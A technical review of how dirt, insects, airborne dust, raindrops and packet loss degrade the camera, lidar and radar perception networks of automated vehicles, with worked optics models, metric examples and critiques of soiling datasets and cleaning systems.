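# Sensor Noise and Transmission Errors in the Deep Perception Networks of Vehicles

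## From the road scene to the network's input

Vehicles with driver assistance or automated driving use deep neural networks, called perception networks, to determine from camera, lidar and radar data where other road users are, where the lane runs and how much free space lies ahead. Dirt, water, ageing electronics and data loss can change this input even when the road itself has not changed. Such a change is called a perturbation, and a perception network's robustness is how well it maintains its performance when its input contains one.

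A car is on a country road in summer, and an insect has burst on its windscreen, leaving a smear just in front of the forward camera. The smear lies between the camera and a pedestrian at the roadside. Through clean glass, the network would have output a box around the pedestrian. The smear doesn't change the pedestrian, the road or the light, but it turns the part of the image showing the pedestrian into a dull blur, and the network outputs no box.

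### The path of a camera image

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on the security and robustness of vehicle cameras, divides the path of an image into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation, and the applications that use the result. Light from the pedestrian first crosses the air, where rain, fog or airborne dust can scatter or block it, and then reaches the outer surface of the glass. Dust, mud, water and insects on this surface are called soiling, and how much of it a camera collects depends on where the camera is mounted. *WoodScape* (2019), a dataset from wide-angle vehicle cameras, contrasts the front camera, which sits behind the windscreen, with the surround-view cameras on the outside of the body, which are usually unprotected.

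The lens behind the glass directs light onto the image sensor, a grid of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements do not distinguish colours, so a mosaic of colour filters covers them, most often in blocks of one red, one blue and two green. A readout circuit converts the analogue values into numbers, line by line in many sensors. Scratches and condensation occur on the lens, while dead pixels and electronic noise arise in the image sensor.

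The camera then serialises the image into a stream of data and sends it down a cable to a receiver, which reconstructs the image. Interference or a bad connector can corrupt bits on the way. Where the data travels in packets, the receiving computer holds them in a buffer, a queue in memory. Software then collects the packets and assembles them into a frame, which is one complete camera image or lidar scan. If packets arrive faster than the software removes them, the buffer fills and the computer discards new packets. This buffer overflow causes packet loss, so part of the frame never reaches the perception network even though the sensor measured it correctly.

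The raw data then goes to the image signal processor, whose main job is demosaicing. This fills in the two colour values that each pixel lacks, typically from the values of its neighbours, so one wrong number in the raw data can spread to the surrounding pixels. The processor may also remove noise, reduce the number of bits per pixel, scale, crop and compress. Kühr and colleagues stress that their layers are conceptual and that the hardware varies. If the image processor sits inside the camera housing, a transmission error affects the processed image instead of the raw values. Software also uses the processed image to set exposure and gain for the next one, so a large dark stain could in principle change the brightness of the clean part of the picture too.

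A tracker links the network's detections in successive frames into objects with a position and a speed. A planner then chooses the path and braking. *Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) places the storage of data over time in this late, object-level stage. Perturbations of the sensor data affect this stage only through the network's errors, which the tracker either compensates for or passes on.

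### How the three sensors measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. That makes it the best of the three sensors for identifying objects, but it measures distance only indirectly, through geometry.

A lidar sends out laser light and times its return. If an echo returns after time *t*, the distance is *d = ct/2*, where *c* is the speed of light; a delay of 400 nanoseconds means 60 metres. The measurements form a cloud of points in space. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) distinguishes three ways to obtain the delay: timing a pulse directly, comparing the phase of a continuous beam whose brightness rises and falls, and comparing frequencies in a beam whose frequency changes steadily. The frequency method also gives each point's radial speed, the speed at which it approaches or recedes. According to *AevaScenes*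 (2026), a pulsed lidar can only infer speed from the difference between successive scans. That dataset was recorded with six frequency-modulated lidars at ten frames a second and has about 508,000 points per frame.

Automotive radar applies the frequency method to radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz. It transmits chirps, short signals whose frequency climbs at a constant rate *K*. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal has climbed further, and for a stationary object the two frequencies differ by *f = 2Kd/c*. If the chirp climbs 20 megahertz per microsecond, the difference for the object at 60 metres is 8 megahertz. *A recurrent CNN for online object detection on raw radar frames* (2022) explains that a second Fourier transform, across successive chirps, gives radial speed, and a third, across the antennas, gives direction. The result is usually a short list of targets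 with position, radial speed and strength of reflection, and the paper notes that this processing discards part of the information in the signal. Radar works far better in darkness and bad weather than the optical sensors do. However, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a classification of camera, lidar and radar faults, points out that matter on the radar's cover weakens the signal and that multiple reflections create ghost targets.

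### What the networks output and what the scores count

A detection network outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1. A segmentation network assigns every pixel a class, such as road, pavement, car or person. Both are scored by comparing their output with labels, usually drawn by people.

For detection, the comparison starts with intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, give 0.5 as the typical threshold for a correct detection. Suppose a labelled pedestrian fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the network's box is the same size but 25 pixels to one side. The IoU is 75/125, or 0.6, so the detection is correct. At 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 60/140, about 0.43, which counts as two errors, a false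 detection and a missed pedestrian.

Precision is the share of the output boxes that are hits. Recall is the share of the labelled objects that the network found. Suppose a small test set contains five pedestrians and the network outputs five boxes for them, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence of the box | Hit? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
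| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

A system that accepts only boxes with a confidence above 0.5 keeps four of them and has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. If the smear hides the pedestrian whose box had a confidence of 0.60, recall drops to 0.40 and precision to 0.67. If it also covers the shadow that caused the false box at 0.70, precision rises to 1.00. Precision alone is therefore a poor guide to the effect of soiling, since it can be higher than with clean glass even though the network misses one more pedestrian.

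Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, so it does not depend on one chosen threshold. A common convention assigns each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. Under this convention, average precision is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55 in the clean case and 0.40 in both smeared cases. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. If the same network's average precision for cars is 0.90 with or without the insect, mAP over the two classes falls only from 0.725 to 0.65.

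Segmentation has its own score, mean intersection over union (mIoU). *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), the paper behind a widely used collection of labelled street images, computes the IoU of a class as TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of pixels correctly given that class, wrongly given it, and wrongly given another class, over the whole test set. The mIoU is the mean over classes. Because the score counts pixels, large objects affect it more than small ones. If a test set has a million pedestrian pixels, and the network labels 800,000 of them correctly but also labels 100,000 other pixels as pedestrian, the IoU is 800,000/1,100,000, or 0.7273. If a smear on the lens then makes the network miss a distant pedestrian whose 400 pixels it had labelled correctly, the IoU falls only to 0.7269. The Cityscapes paper adds a second score for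 road users, which weights the pixel counts to assess how well the labelling represents each individual. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the supplier Bosch object more broadly that average scores treat every object alike, although near objects usually matter more for safety than far ones.

### From a weakness in the network to a failure of the vehicle

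*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), a short paper from Volkswagen and the supplier Valeo, defines a lack of robustness as "a reduction in performance of the DNN due to perturbations" in the input data (DNN stands for deep neural network, HAD for highly automated driving). It gives the field's standard list of perturbations: sensor noise caused by dust, dirt, rain drops or smashed insects, and transmission errors such as packet loss through buffer overflow (the paper prints "packaging loss", evidently a slip).

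Sämann and colleagues list lack of robustness as one of five "insufficiencies" of a network, alongside weaknesses in generalization, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. An insufficiency is systematic and latent, meaning that it is present in the trained network but has no effect until particular input, called triggering data, arrives. The insufficiency and the triggering data together produce an error, which is a measurable malfunction of the network. Errors include missed objects, false detections, wrong sizes or positions, unreliable confidence values, and answers that take too long. A failure is a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as unnecessary braking.

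In the case of the insect, the insufficiency is the network's inability to recognise a person from a blurred or partly hidden outline. The smeared image is the triggering data, and the missing box is the error. Whether a failure follows depends on the rest of the system and on the situation. The pedestrian may be walking away from the road, in which case the car should drive on. A radar or lidar behind its own, clean cover may detect the person. *SoilingNet* (2019), a paper on detecting dirty camera lenses, notes that parts of a soiled image may remain clean and usable, so a pedestrian who takes two steps can come back into view. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network misreads an unfamiliar stop sign as a different sign that also requires the car to stop, so by luck the car still stops.

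How long a fault lasts also matters. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 46 centimetres between frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second. If packet loss ruins a single frame, a tracker can carry the pedestrian forward from the previous frame at little risk. A smear stays until the glass is cleaned, and the car travels 28 metres in two seconds. A detection that flickers on and off falls between these two cases, and Abrecht and colleagues single it out as a difficulty for trackers and for components that fuse several sensors.

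One weakness of the definition is that it attributes every loss of performance under perturbation to the network. A thick enough smear removes the pedestrian from the image, and no network could find the person in that frame. Part of any measured loss is therefore missing information, which better training cannot recover.

The list also includes two kinds of cause that safety engineers treat separately. Possenti and colleagues classify a buffer overflow in a sensor's embedded software as a fault in the strict sense, because something in the system malfunctions. They treat dirt and rain as triggering conditions, which are conditions in a driving scene that set off a hazardous response from a system in which nothing is broken. The insect and the lost packet both damage the network's input, but the people who have to prevent them work on different problems.

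### Perturbed input, unfamiliar scenes and attacks

Sämann and colleagues count adversarial attacks among the perturbations. In these attacks, a person designs a pattern to change the network's output and puts it on a sticker attached to an object or to the camera lens. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), lists common perturbations and attacks separately. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on security and 35 on robustness and found that researchers in the two fields often work in parallel with little awareness of each other. The distinction is useful because an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm, whereas an insect lands at random, so good results against one are weak evidence of robustness to the other. Abrecht and colleagues note that training against attacks can even make a network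 less robust to some ordinary corruptions.

Unfamiliar scenes cause a different kind of problem. Machine learning normally assumes that the data in use comes from the same distribution as the training data, and Houben and colleagues note that changing weather and camera set-ups break this assumption on the road. Sämann and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance a lack of generalization. It can arise outside the operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, speed and light conditions for which the system was built, but also well within it. Their example is a network trained on European-looking cities and then used in Asia. Even if every image there is flawless, the network needs other training data. Cleaning the lens would not help, as it does with the insect, where the scene itself is ordinary.

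An input can still be both perturbed and unfamiliar, because perturbation depends on the origin of the change and unfamiliarity depends on the images used in training. If a developer adds thousands of images with dirty glass to the training set, dirt becomes familiar but is still a perturbation.

Rain best shows the overlap between robustness and generalization. Drops on the glass distort the image without changing the road, so Sämann and colleagues list rain drops under robustness. But rain also changes the scene. The asphalt darkens and reflects headlights, the sky dims, and hoods and umbrellas hide pedestrians. Even a clean camera would record these changes, and a network trained mostly on dry days may do badly on them, which is why the same paper lists weather under generalization. A tester therefore cannot tell from a lower score on rainy images which weakness caused it. To find out,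 the tester can film a dry street through glass sprayed with water, and then a wet street through dry glass.

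## Dust, dirt and insects on the camera's glass

A vehicle camera focuses on distant objects, so a grain of dust or a burst insect on the glass in front of it appears as a soft-edged patch, often wider in the image than a pedestrian behind it. The size of the patch depends on the size of the stain, the lens aperture and the distance between the stain and the lens.

### Why a speck becomes a wide patch

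Light from a distant point reaches the camera as a bundle of almost parallel rays, which the lens focuses onto a single pixel. The bundle is as wide as the entrance pupil, the opening of the lens as it appears from the front. A grain of dust on the glass blocks part of the light in any bundle it sits in. The bundles of neighbouring pixels cross the glass at nearly the same spot, so one grain can slightly dim thousands of pixels.

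Willson, Maimone and colleagues worked out this geometry for the cameras of NASA's Mars rovers in *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses* (2005). If a grain is clearly smaller than the pupil, the patch has the size and shape of the pupil, and the grain's size affects only how dark the patch is. If a stain is clearly larger than the pupil, the patch follows the stain's outline and has a core that no light reaches. To test the model, they scattered particles of about 0.25, 0.5 and 1 millimetre on a window 22 millimetres in front of the lens. The patches measured 90 to 102 pixels across with a 1.1-millimetre pupil (predicted 98) and 191 to 203 pixels with a 2.2-millimetre pupil (predicted 195). They could not check the predicted darkness because the real particles varied too much in size.

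For illustration, if a camera's pupil is 2 millimetres wide, a grain of 0.5 millimetres blocks (0.5/2)², or about 6%, of the light. An insect stain of width *D* at a distance *w* from a pupil of width *p* completely hides an angle of 2·arctan((*D* − *p*)/2*w*) and dims the image out to an angle of 2·arctan((*D* + *p*)/2*w*).

| Matter on the glass | Glass 50 mm from the pupil | Glass 10 mm from the pupil |
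| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 mm grain, width of the faint patch | 2.9° | 14° |
| 4 mm stain, width of the hidden core | 2.3° | 11° |
| 4 mm stain, width of the whole patch | 6.9° | 33° |

A pedestrian half a metre wide spans about 1 degree at 30 metres. For a camera behind the windscreen, with the stain on the glass 50 millimetres from the camera's pupil, the core of the stain is more than twice as wide as the pedestrian. It can cover the pedestrian's width but not the full height of about 3 degrees, so the head or the feet remain in the dimmed ring around the core.

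As the car approaches, a stationary pedestrian soon slides out from behind the stain, but one on a collision course stays behind it for longer. If a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour and a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side walks towards its path at 5 kilometres an hour, they will collide. Until then, the pedestrian stays in the same direction as seen from the car, and becomes wider than the stain's core only about 12 metres before the collision, with less than a second left.

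Surround-view cameras are affected more because their outer glass sits close to the pupil. At a distance of 10 millimetres, the same insect hides about 11 degrees of the view. These cameras watch the area within roughly ten metres of the car, where people look larger, but the insect can still hide a whole person ten metres away. The cameras also get dirty more easily, because tyres throw mud at them and no wiper reaches them.

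Dust can also lie on the image sensor itself, where its shadow covers a smaller area because the lens doesn't spread it as widely. *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving* (Augustine, Schwab and colleagues, 2024) treats this dust as a manufacturing defect, in which factory debris covers the pixels beneath it.

### Light removed and light added

Dirt has two effects on the light. It absorbs or deflects part of what comes from the road, and it scatters other light into the lens. Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, are the source of the image model that combines them:

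*I = a·I₀ + b*

Here *I₀* is the clean image, *a* is the share of light that passes (1 for clean glass, 0 for an opaque stain) and *b* is the brightness that the dirt adds. All three vary from pixel to pixel. In the original paper, this added brightness is the product of a pattern fixed by the dirt and the total outside light that falls on the lens.

To test the model, Gu and colleagues projected shifting checkerboards onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. The black squares gave off no light, so any light the camera recorded there was scattered. The sum of the two measured parts matched a photograph of the fully lit scene to within 0.6% on average. The scattered light depended on the total illumination, not on the part of the scene behind the dirt.

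Wherever *a* is above zero, a pedestrian's outline is still in the image but weaker. How well a network can use it depends largely on *b*. If, again for illustration, a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 and the wall behind it 80, their contrast, defined as the difference divided by the sum, is 40/120, or 0.33. A film of dirt with *a* = 0.7 and no scattering reduces these values to 28 and 56, and the contrast stays at 0.33. On an overcast day *b* might be 10, which gives 38 and 66 and a contrast of 0.27. With a low sun ahead, *b* might be 100, which gives 128 and 156 and a contrast of 0.10. The difference between coat and wall is 28 in all three cases, but the camera may respond to the bright patch with a shorter exposure, which shrinks the difference as well.

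Dirt on the glass can scatter sunlight into the image even when the sun is outside the field of view. *Scattering from Particulate Contaminants*, a chapter on stray light in optics, shows an example caused by particles. If the scattered light makes a patch of the image so bright that the sensor saturates, the detail in that patch is lost. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes this problem for glare in general.

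The simple model is also least reliable in low sun. It assumes that the dirt scatters light from all directions about equally, and Gu and colleagues note that this assumption fails when the incoming light is extremely uneven. A stain that hardly matters on one drive may therefore be much worse when the sun comes from another direction. The model also assumes a thin layer that only dims and scatters light, but a wet or greasy smear bends light too, so it blurs the scene as water drops do.

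### Dust in the air

Dust raised by wind or by the vehicle in front removes and adds light much as dirt on the lens does, but its effect grows with distance. The standard model for haze is *I = I₀·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))*, where *d* is the distance to the object, *β* the density of the haze and *A* the brightness of the lit dust. A cloud that lets 80% of the light through over 10 metres lets through only 33% over 50 metres. Distant cars therefore fade first, while the kerb beside the vehicle stays clear. A stain on the glass hides one direction at every distance. Washing the lens does not prevent the loss of contrast that Possenti and colleagues list as an effect of airborne dust, or the spurious points they list for ranging sensors.

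Measurements with real airborne dust are rare. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports a test in which a pickup truck raised dust by driving past the cameras on an unpaved test track. The researchers then tested a segmentation network on image sets in which dusty images gradually replaced clear daytime images from the same place. The network's IoU fell as the share of dusty images rose. The two ends of that curve are the most informative, since a mixture of easy and hard images will usually score in between. The density of the dust also changed from frame to frame, so developers cannot use the result to determine at what visibility the network stops being usable.

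### The soiling datasets

Most published research on dirt on vehicle cameras comes from one group of recordings by the supplier Valeo. The team put dirt on the lenses by hand, drove for a while and repeated the process. Annotators drew rough polygons around the soiled areas. *SoilingNet* used the first large collection, and WoodScape made part of it public. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) added images and finer classes. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) added artificial dirt to clean images.

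| Work | Images | Classes of soiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SoilingNet* | 76,448 | transparent, opaque |
| *WoodScape*, public part | 5,000 | transparent, semi-transparent, opaque |
| Das and colleagues | 105,987 | transparent, semi-transparent, opaque |
| Uřičář and colleagues | 10,000 pairs, clean and artificially soiled | soiling mask |

SoilingNet's classes describe what a person can still see through the dirt. A region is opaque if nobody can tell what lies behind it, so even water can be opaque. This suits a cleaning system, which has to react to any obstruction, but it means the data cannot show whether mud does more harm than dust.

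In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found serious flaws in the 5,000 public images. The images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the official split puts frames from the same run in both the training set and the test set, so a network tested on it has in effect already seen the test scenes. The labels are also unreliable. In 685 images the annotation is plainly wrong, for example cut off at an edge; in 519 more the boundary between transparent and semi-transparent is unclear; and in about 1,375 the annotators applied the classes inconsistently. If these groups do not overlap, they make up about half of the public data.

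With a new data split that keeps each run together, the best of nine segmentation networks labelled 94.0% of the pixels correctly. Beránek and colleagues compare this with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet, but warn that the two used different amounts of data. The comparison is even weaker than that warning suggests, because they took TiledSoilingNet's tiles to be 4 × 4 pixels, whereas Das and colleagues divided the whole image into a grid of 4 × 4 tiles. The 87.4% therefore measures accuracy on sixteen large areas per image.

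### What dirt costs a network

None of these recordings can directly show how much worse a network performs because of dirt, since nobody has the same scene at the same moment through a clean lens. Uřičář and colleagues therefore added synthetic dirt to clean images. One network, trained on real clean and soiled images, produced a soiled version *D* of a clean image *I₀*. A second network marked the dirt in *D*, and smoothing gave a mask *m* with values between 0 and 1. The final image is (1 − *m*)·*I₀* + *m*·*D*. This has the same form as the optical model, with *a* = 1 − *m* and *b* = *m*·*D*, but *b* depends on the first network's training images rather than on the light that would fall on the lens.

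They then trained a segmentation network, DeepLabV3+, once on clean and once on soiled images, and tested both versions on both kinds. The scores are mIoU in per cent:

| Dataset and training images | Tested on clean images | Tested on soiled images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WoodScape, clean | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| WoodScape, soiled | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Cityscapes, clean | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Cityscapes, soiled | 35.5 | 38.0 |

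On WoodScape, dirt lowered the ordinary network's score by 21.8 points, well over a third. Training on soiled images recovered 13.4 of those points but lowered the score on clean images by 4.5. This gives only a rough idea of how much of the loss comes from weakness in the network and how much from missing information, because the retrained network had labels for the areas behind the dirt and learned to guess from the surroundings what was there. Uřičář and colleagues call these guesses less reliable. The Cityscapes figures deserve less weight, because the score of 38.1 on clean images is far below what DeepLabV3+ can reach on that dataset.

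The same generator also produced the training and test images, so the retrained network may do worse on real dirt. In another experiment in the paper, a network for detecting dirt scored 47% on real images after training only on generated ones, compared with 74% after training on real ones. Training on both raised the score to 92%, so generated images seem useful as an addition to real ones rather than a replacement.

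More recent work uses nuScenes, a public driving dataset with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Kumar, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, heavily blurred the parts of nuScenes images that fell inside the outlines of WoodScape's stains. The network had to mark vehicles on a map seen from above. With cameras alone, its IoU fell from 47.4 to 34.3, a relative loss of 28%. With radar and lidar added, it fell from 64.5 to 54.5, a relative loss of 16%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the other sensors reduce the damage. The absolute benefit is modest, since the loss shrinks only from 13.1 points to 10.0, and much of the drop in relative loss comes from the higher starting score. The full set of sensors with dirty cameras still did better than clean cameras alone, which matters more for safety.

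Blurring imitates condensation better than mud, which blocks light. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) comes closer to mud. It scatters patches over a 10 × 10 grid at three levels of severity and makes them stronger where the image is bright, because dirt stands out more against a bright background. This is plausible for blocked light, since a stain in front of the sky removes more light than one in front of asphalt. It does not fit scattered light, which does not depend on what lies behind the dirt, according to measurements by Gu and colleagues. The losses reported in these studies therefore depend on which kind of dirt the researchers simulated, and none of the studies includes a low sun.

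### Insects

Insects appear in almost every list of things that disturb a vehicle camera, but there seem to be no published figures for how much they reduce a perception network's performance. Ford's article *Self-Driving Bugaloo* describes a home-made "bug launcher" that shot insects at vehicle sensors at high speed, and artificial bird droppings smeared on camera lenses, but gives no results for the networks. According to AutoVision News' *Sensor Cleaning Tech*, the problem is worse for a camera than for a driver because a single insect can cover a sensor's small lens, while a person can look round a splatter on the windscreen.

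The soiling datasets do not fill the gap in evidence on insects. Uřičář and colleagues name mud, dirt, water and foam as the main sources of the soiling they study, and the classes would not separate insects from mud in any case. An insect stain is small, probably has an opaque centre and a greasy rim, and sits on surfaces that face forwards. The artificial dirt in *Let's Get Dirty* often covers large parts of a wide-angle image. A loss of 21.8 points in mIoU is therefore not a usable estimate of the effect of an insect stain, which may barely change the average score while hiding a pedestrian the vehicle needs to detect. For now, the geometry of the stain is better evidence of its effect than any benchmark.

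### Detecting dirt and washing it off

An automatic cleaning system must first detect the dirt. TiledSoilingNet does this with a small addition to the vehicle's existing object-detection network, which requires little extra computation. It divides the image into tiles and estimates what fraction of each tile is clean, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque, with the four fractions adding up to 1.

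Earlier systems gave each tile only its most likely class and started a wash when most tiles were not classed as clean. In an example from Das and colleagues, a tile scores 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent, and the system classes it as clean although the three dirty classes add up to 53%. With coverage, a developer can instead set a threshold, such as starting a wash whenever more than a fifth of any tile in the direction of travel is opaque.

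Such a threshold works for mud but not for a small insect. If a front camera's image spans 50 by 31 degrees and the system uses the 4 × 4 grid, the 2.3-degree core of the insect stain fills only about 4% of one tile. Estimates of opaque dirt coverage are typically off by about 10 percentage points, so the system cannot reliably tell this tile from a clean one. In the same image, SoilingNet's 64 × 64 pixel tiles would each span 2.5 degrees, and the core could fill two thirds of one. But finer tiles require more computation and more exact labels.

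A lower threshold produces more false alarms, and each one uses water from a tank that needs refilling. The system in SoilingNet sprays warm water, and some systems then blow away the remaining drops with air, because the drops disturb the image until they are gone. In SoilingNet's tile-level test, recall was about 99% or higher for all four cameras, but precision was 59 to 71%, so up to 41% of alarms were false.

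In the test data of Das and colleagues, a third of the tiles were dirty. The network classified 9% of the clean tiles as dirty and missed under 1% of the dirty ones, so 85% of its alarms were correct. That share would be lower on the road, where lenses are clean most of the time. If only one tile in a hundred were dirty, the same error rates would result in 10% of the alarms being correct.

Dirt stays in the same place in the image while the scenery moves past, so a system can wait until a tile has looked dirty for several seconds before starting the pump. This removes many false alarms from motion blur, which SoilingNet often confused with transparent dirt. It helps less with clouds, which also hardly move in the image on a long straight road. Das and colleagues found that their network confused clouds with opaque dirt, mostly on motorways. Waiting also means that the car drives longer with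 a dirty lens.

Companies now sell systems that both detect and remove dirt, such as the modular one advertised by the engineering company IAV, which cleans only where needed. Independent comparisons are hard to make because, according to a literature search by Scheiber (2024) in *Verschmutzungseinfluss auf kamerabasierte Fahrfunktionen*, there was no standardised way to test driver assistance with dirty sensors. Even when testing the same sensor, people apply the dirt differently, so *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus* (2026) proposes a machine to apply it.

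### Dirt that stays

Thick mud dries quickly and may remain after several washes. Washing can't remove scratches, which look much like dirt to a detector, or dust on the image sensor, which sits behind the lens. If a tile still looks dirty after a set number of washes, the system should stop washing and treat that part of the image as unreliable. In a car with driver assistance, it can warn the driver. A driverless vehicle has to lower its confidence in detections from the affected area, rely on other sensors, or slow down and stop. SoilingNet argues against switching off all camera functions as soon as a stain appears.

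Software can also try to restore the image. If *a* and *b* are known, the clean image is *I₀ = (I − b)/a*. In a simulation, Gu and colleagues recovered it with an average error of 0.44%. But the division magnifies the sensor's noise, tenfold where only a tenth of the light gets through, and where *a* is zero there is nothing to recover. *Let's See Clearly* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses neighbouring video frames, since something hidden in one frame may be visible in another. This would not help with the pedestrian on a collision course, who stays behind the same stain. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (Li and Cao, 2025) uses a trained network to restore images taken through muddy and dirty glass. *Learned split-spectrum metalens for obstruction-free broadband imaging in the visible* (2026) instead uses a lens designed to suppress obstructions close to the camera, and tests it with simulated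 dirt on Cityscapes scenes.

Restoring a soiled image is safest where some light still passes through the dirt. Where a stain is opaque, a trained network can only fill in what usually appears there, which on most roads is more road surface. If a person is standing behind the stain, the restored image may show no trace of them, and the detection network and any later dirt detector may process it as a clean image. A vehicle that uses such software needs to keep the original soiling mask and pass it to the planner, so that the planner can distinguish the filled-in regions from those the camera recorded.

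## Rain in the air and water drops in front of the camera

Rain changes a camera image in four ways. Falling drops near the camera leave bright streaks, while the far more numerous distant drops merge into a haze that lowers the contrast of objects behind it. Drops on the lens or windscreen bend the light entering the camera. Rain also changes the scene itself by wetting the asphalt, causing spray from tyres and dimming the daylight.

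Streaks and haze are perturbations, like drops on the glass, whereas wet asphalt, reflections and darkness are changes in the scene itself. Spray is a borderline case because the cloud behind a lorry is part of the traffic scene but also hides the lorry's rear lights, much as airborne dust would.

### Streaks and haze

A falling drop appears as a streak because it moves while the camera exposes the image. The streak covers a distance equal to the fall speed times the exposure time, *L = VT*. Larger drops fall faster. For *GSRAIN*, a method for adding rain to reconstructed driving scenes, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2026) fitted the formula *V* = −0.342*D*² + 3.379*D* + 0.340 to measured drops, where *D* is the diameter in millimetres and *V* is the fall speed in metres per second. A drop of 2.4 millimetres falls at about 6.5 metres per second, so its streak covers about 65 millimetres in a 10-millisecond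 exposure and about 13 millimetres in a 2-millisecond exposure.

A shorter exposure also makes the streak stand out more clearly, because the drop covers each point of its trace for a larger share of the exposure. This share is *D/(VT)*, or about 4% at 10 milliseconds and 18% at 2. Drops are usually brighter than the road behind them because they collect light from a very wide angle, often including the sky. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) puts this angle at 165 degrees. If the asphalt has a brightness of 40 and the drop 200, the streak has a brightness of about 46 with the long exposure and 70 with the short one. Streaks hardly show against a bright sky.

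Near drops matter most because a drop's width in pixels is *fD/d*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *D* the drop's diameter and *d* its distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 2.4-millimetre drop is about five pixels wide at half a metre, one pixel wide at 2.4 metres and a tenth of a pixel wide at 24 metres. Its 65-millimetre streak shrinks from 130 pixels to fewer than three over the same range. Tremblay and colleagues calculated that, for the camera of KITTI, a widely used driving dataset from Germany, only 1.24% of drops cover at least one pixel in rain of 50 millimetres per hour, and 0.7% in rain of 5 millimetres per hour. The nearest drops are also out of focus, which makes their streaks wider and fainter.

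The car's speed tilts the streaks. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 139 millimetres in 10 milliseconds, about twice as far as the drop falls in that time. From the moving car, the drops seem to come from a point about 25 degrees above the horizon, and the streaks spread out from that point.

All the drops too small to fill a pixel together form the haze. Tremblay and colleagues calculate the share of light that passes through it as e^(−0.312·*R*^0.67·*d*), where *R* is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. They don't state the unit of distance, but only kilometres give realistic values:

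| Rain rate | Light that passes over 50 m | Light that passes over 100 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mm/h | 93% | 86% |
| 50 mm/h | 81% | 65% |
| 200 mm/h | 58% | 34% |

As with dust, scattered daylight replaces part of the lost light and lowers the contrast further. But in rain of 10 millimetres per hour, the haze only slightly reduces the contrast of a pedestrian 50 metres ahead.

### Drops on the glass

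A drop on the outer glass is flat on one side and strongly curved on the other, so it acts as a small converging lens. Water has a refractive index of 1.33, so if the curved side has a radius *r*, the drop focuses distant light at about *r*/0.33, or three times the radius, ignoring the thickness of the glass. If *r* is 2 millimetres, an upside-down image of the road forms about 6 millimetres behind the drop, and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 30 metres away is about a third of a millimetre high in it. Because the camera is focused on the distant road, it records this image as a blurred patch that mixes light from a wide part of the scene.

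A drop on the windscreen can easily distort a patch of the image large enough to hide a person. If the camera has a 2-millimetre pupil and sits 100 millimetres behind the windscreen, a drop 4 millimetres wide fully distorts the view over about 1.1 degrees, slightly more than the width of a pedestrian at 30 metres, and at least partly distorts it over 3.4 degrees. The drop lets nearly all the light through but sends most of it in the wrong direction, so even a clear drop can hide a person's outline as completely as mud. At night, a single headlamp within the drop's wide field of view can brighten the whole patch.

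Wipers make this disturbance change from frame to frame. If a wiper passes once a second, a camera running at 30 frames a second records 30 images per cycle. The blade crosses the view in a frame or two and leaves the glass almost clear apart from a thin film. Drops then collect until the next wipe. A network may therefore detect a pedestrian early in each cycle and lose the same pedestrian towards the end.

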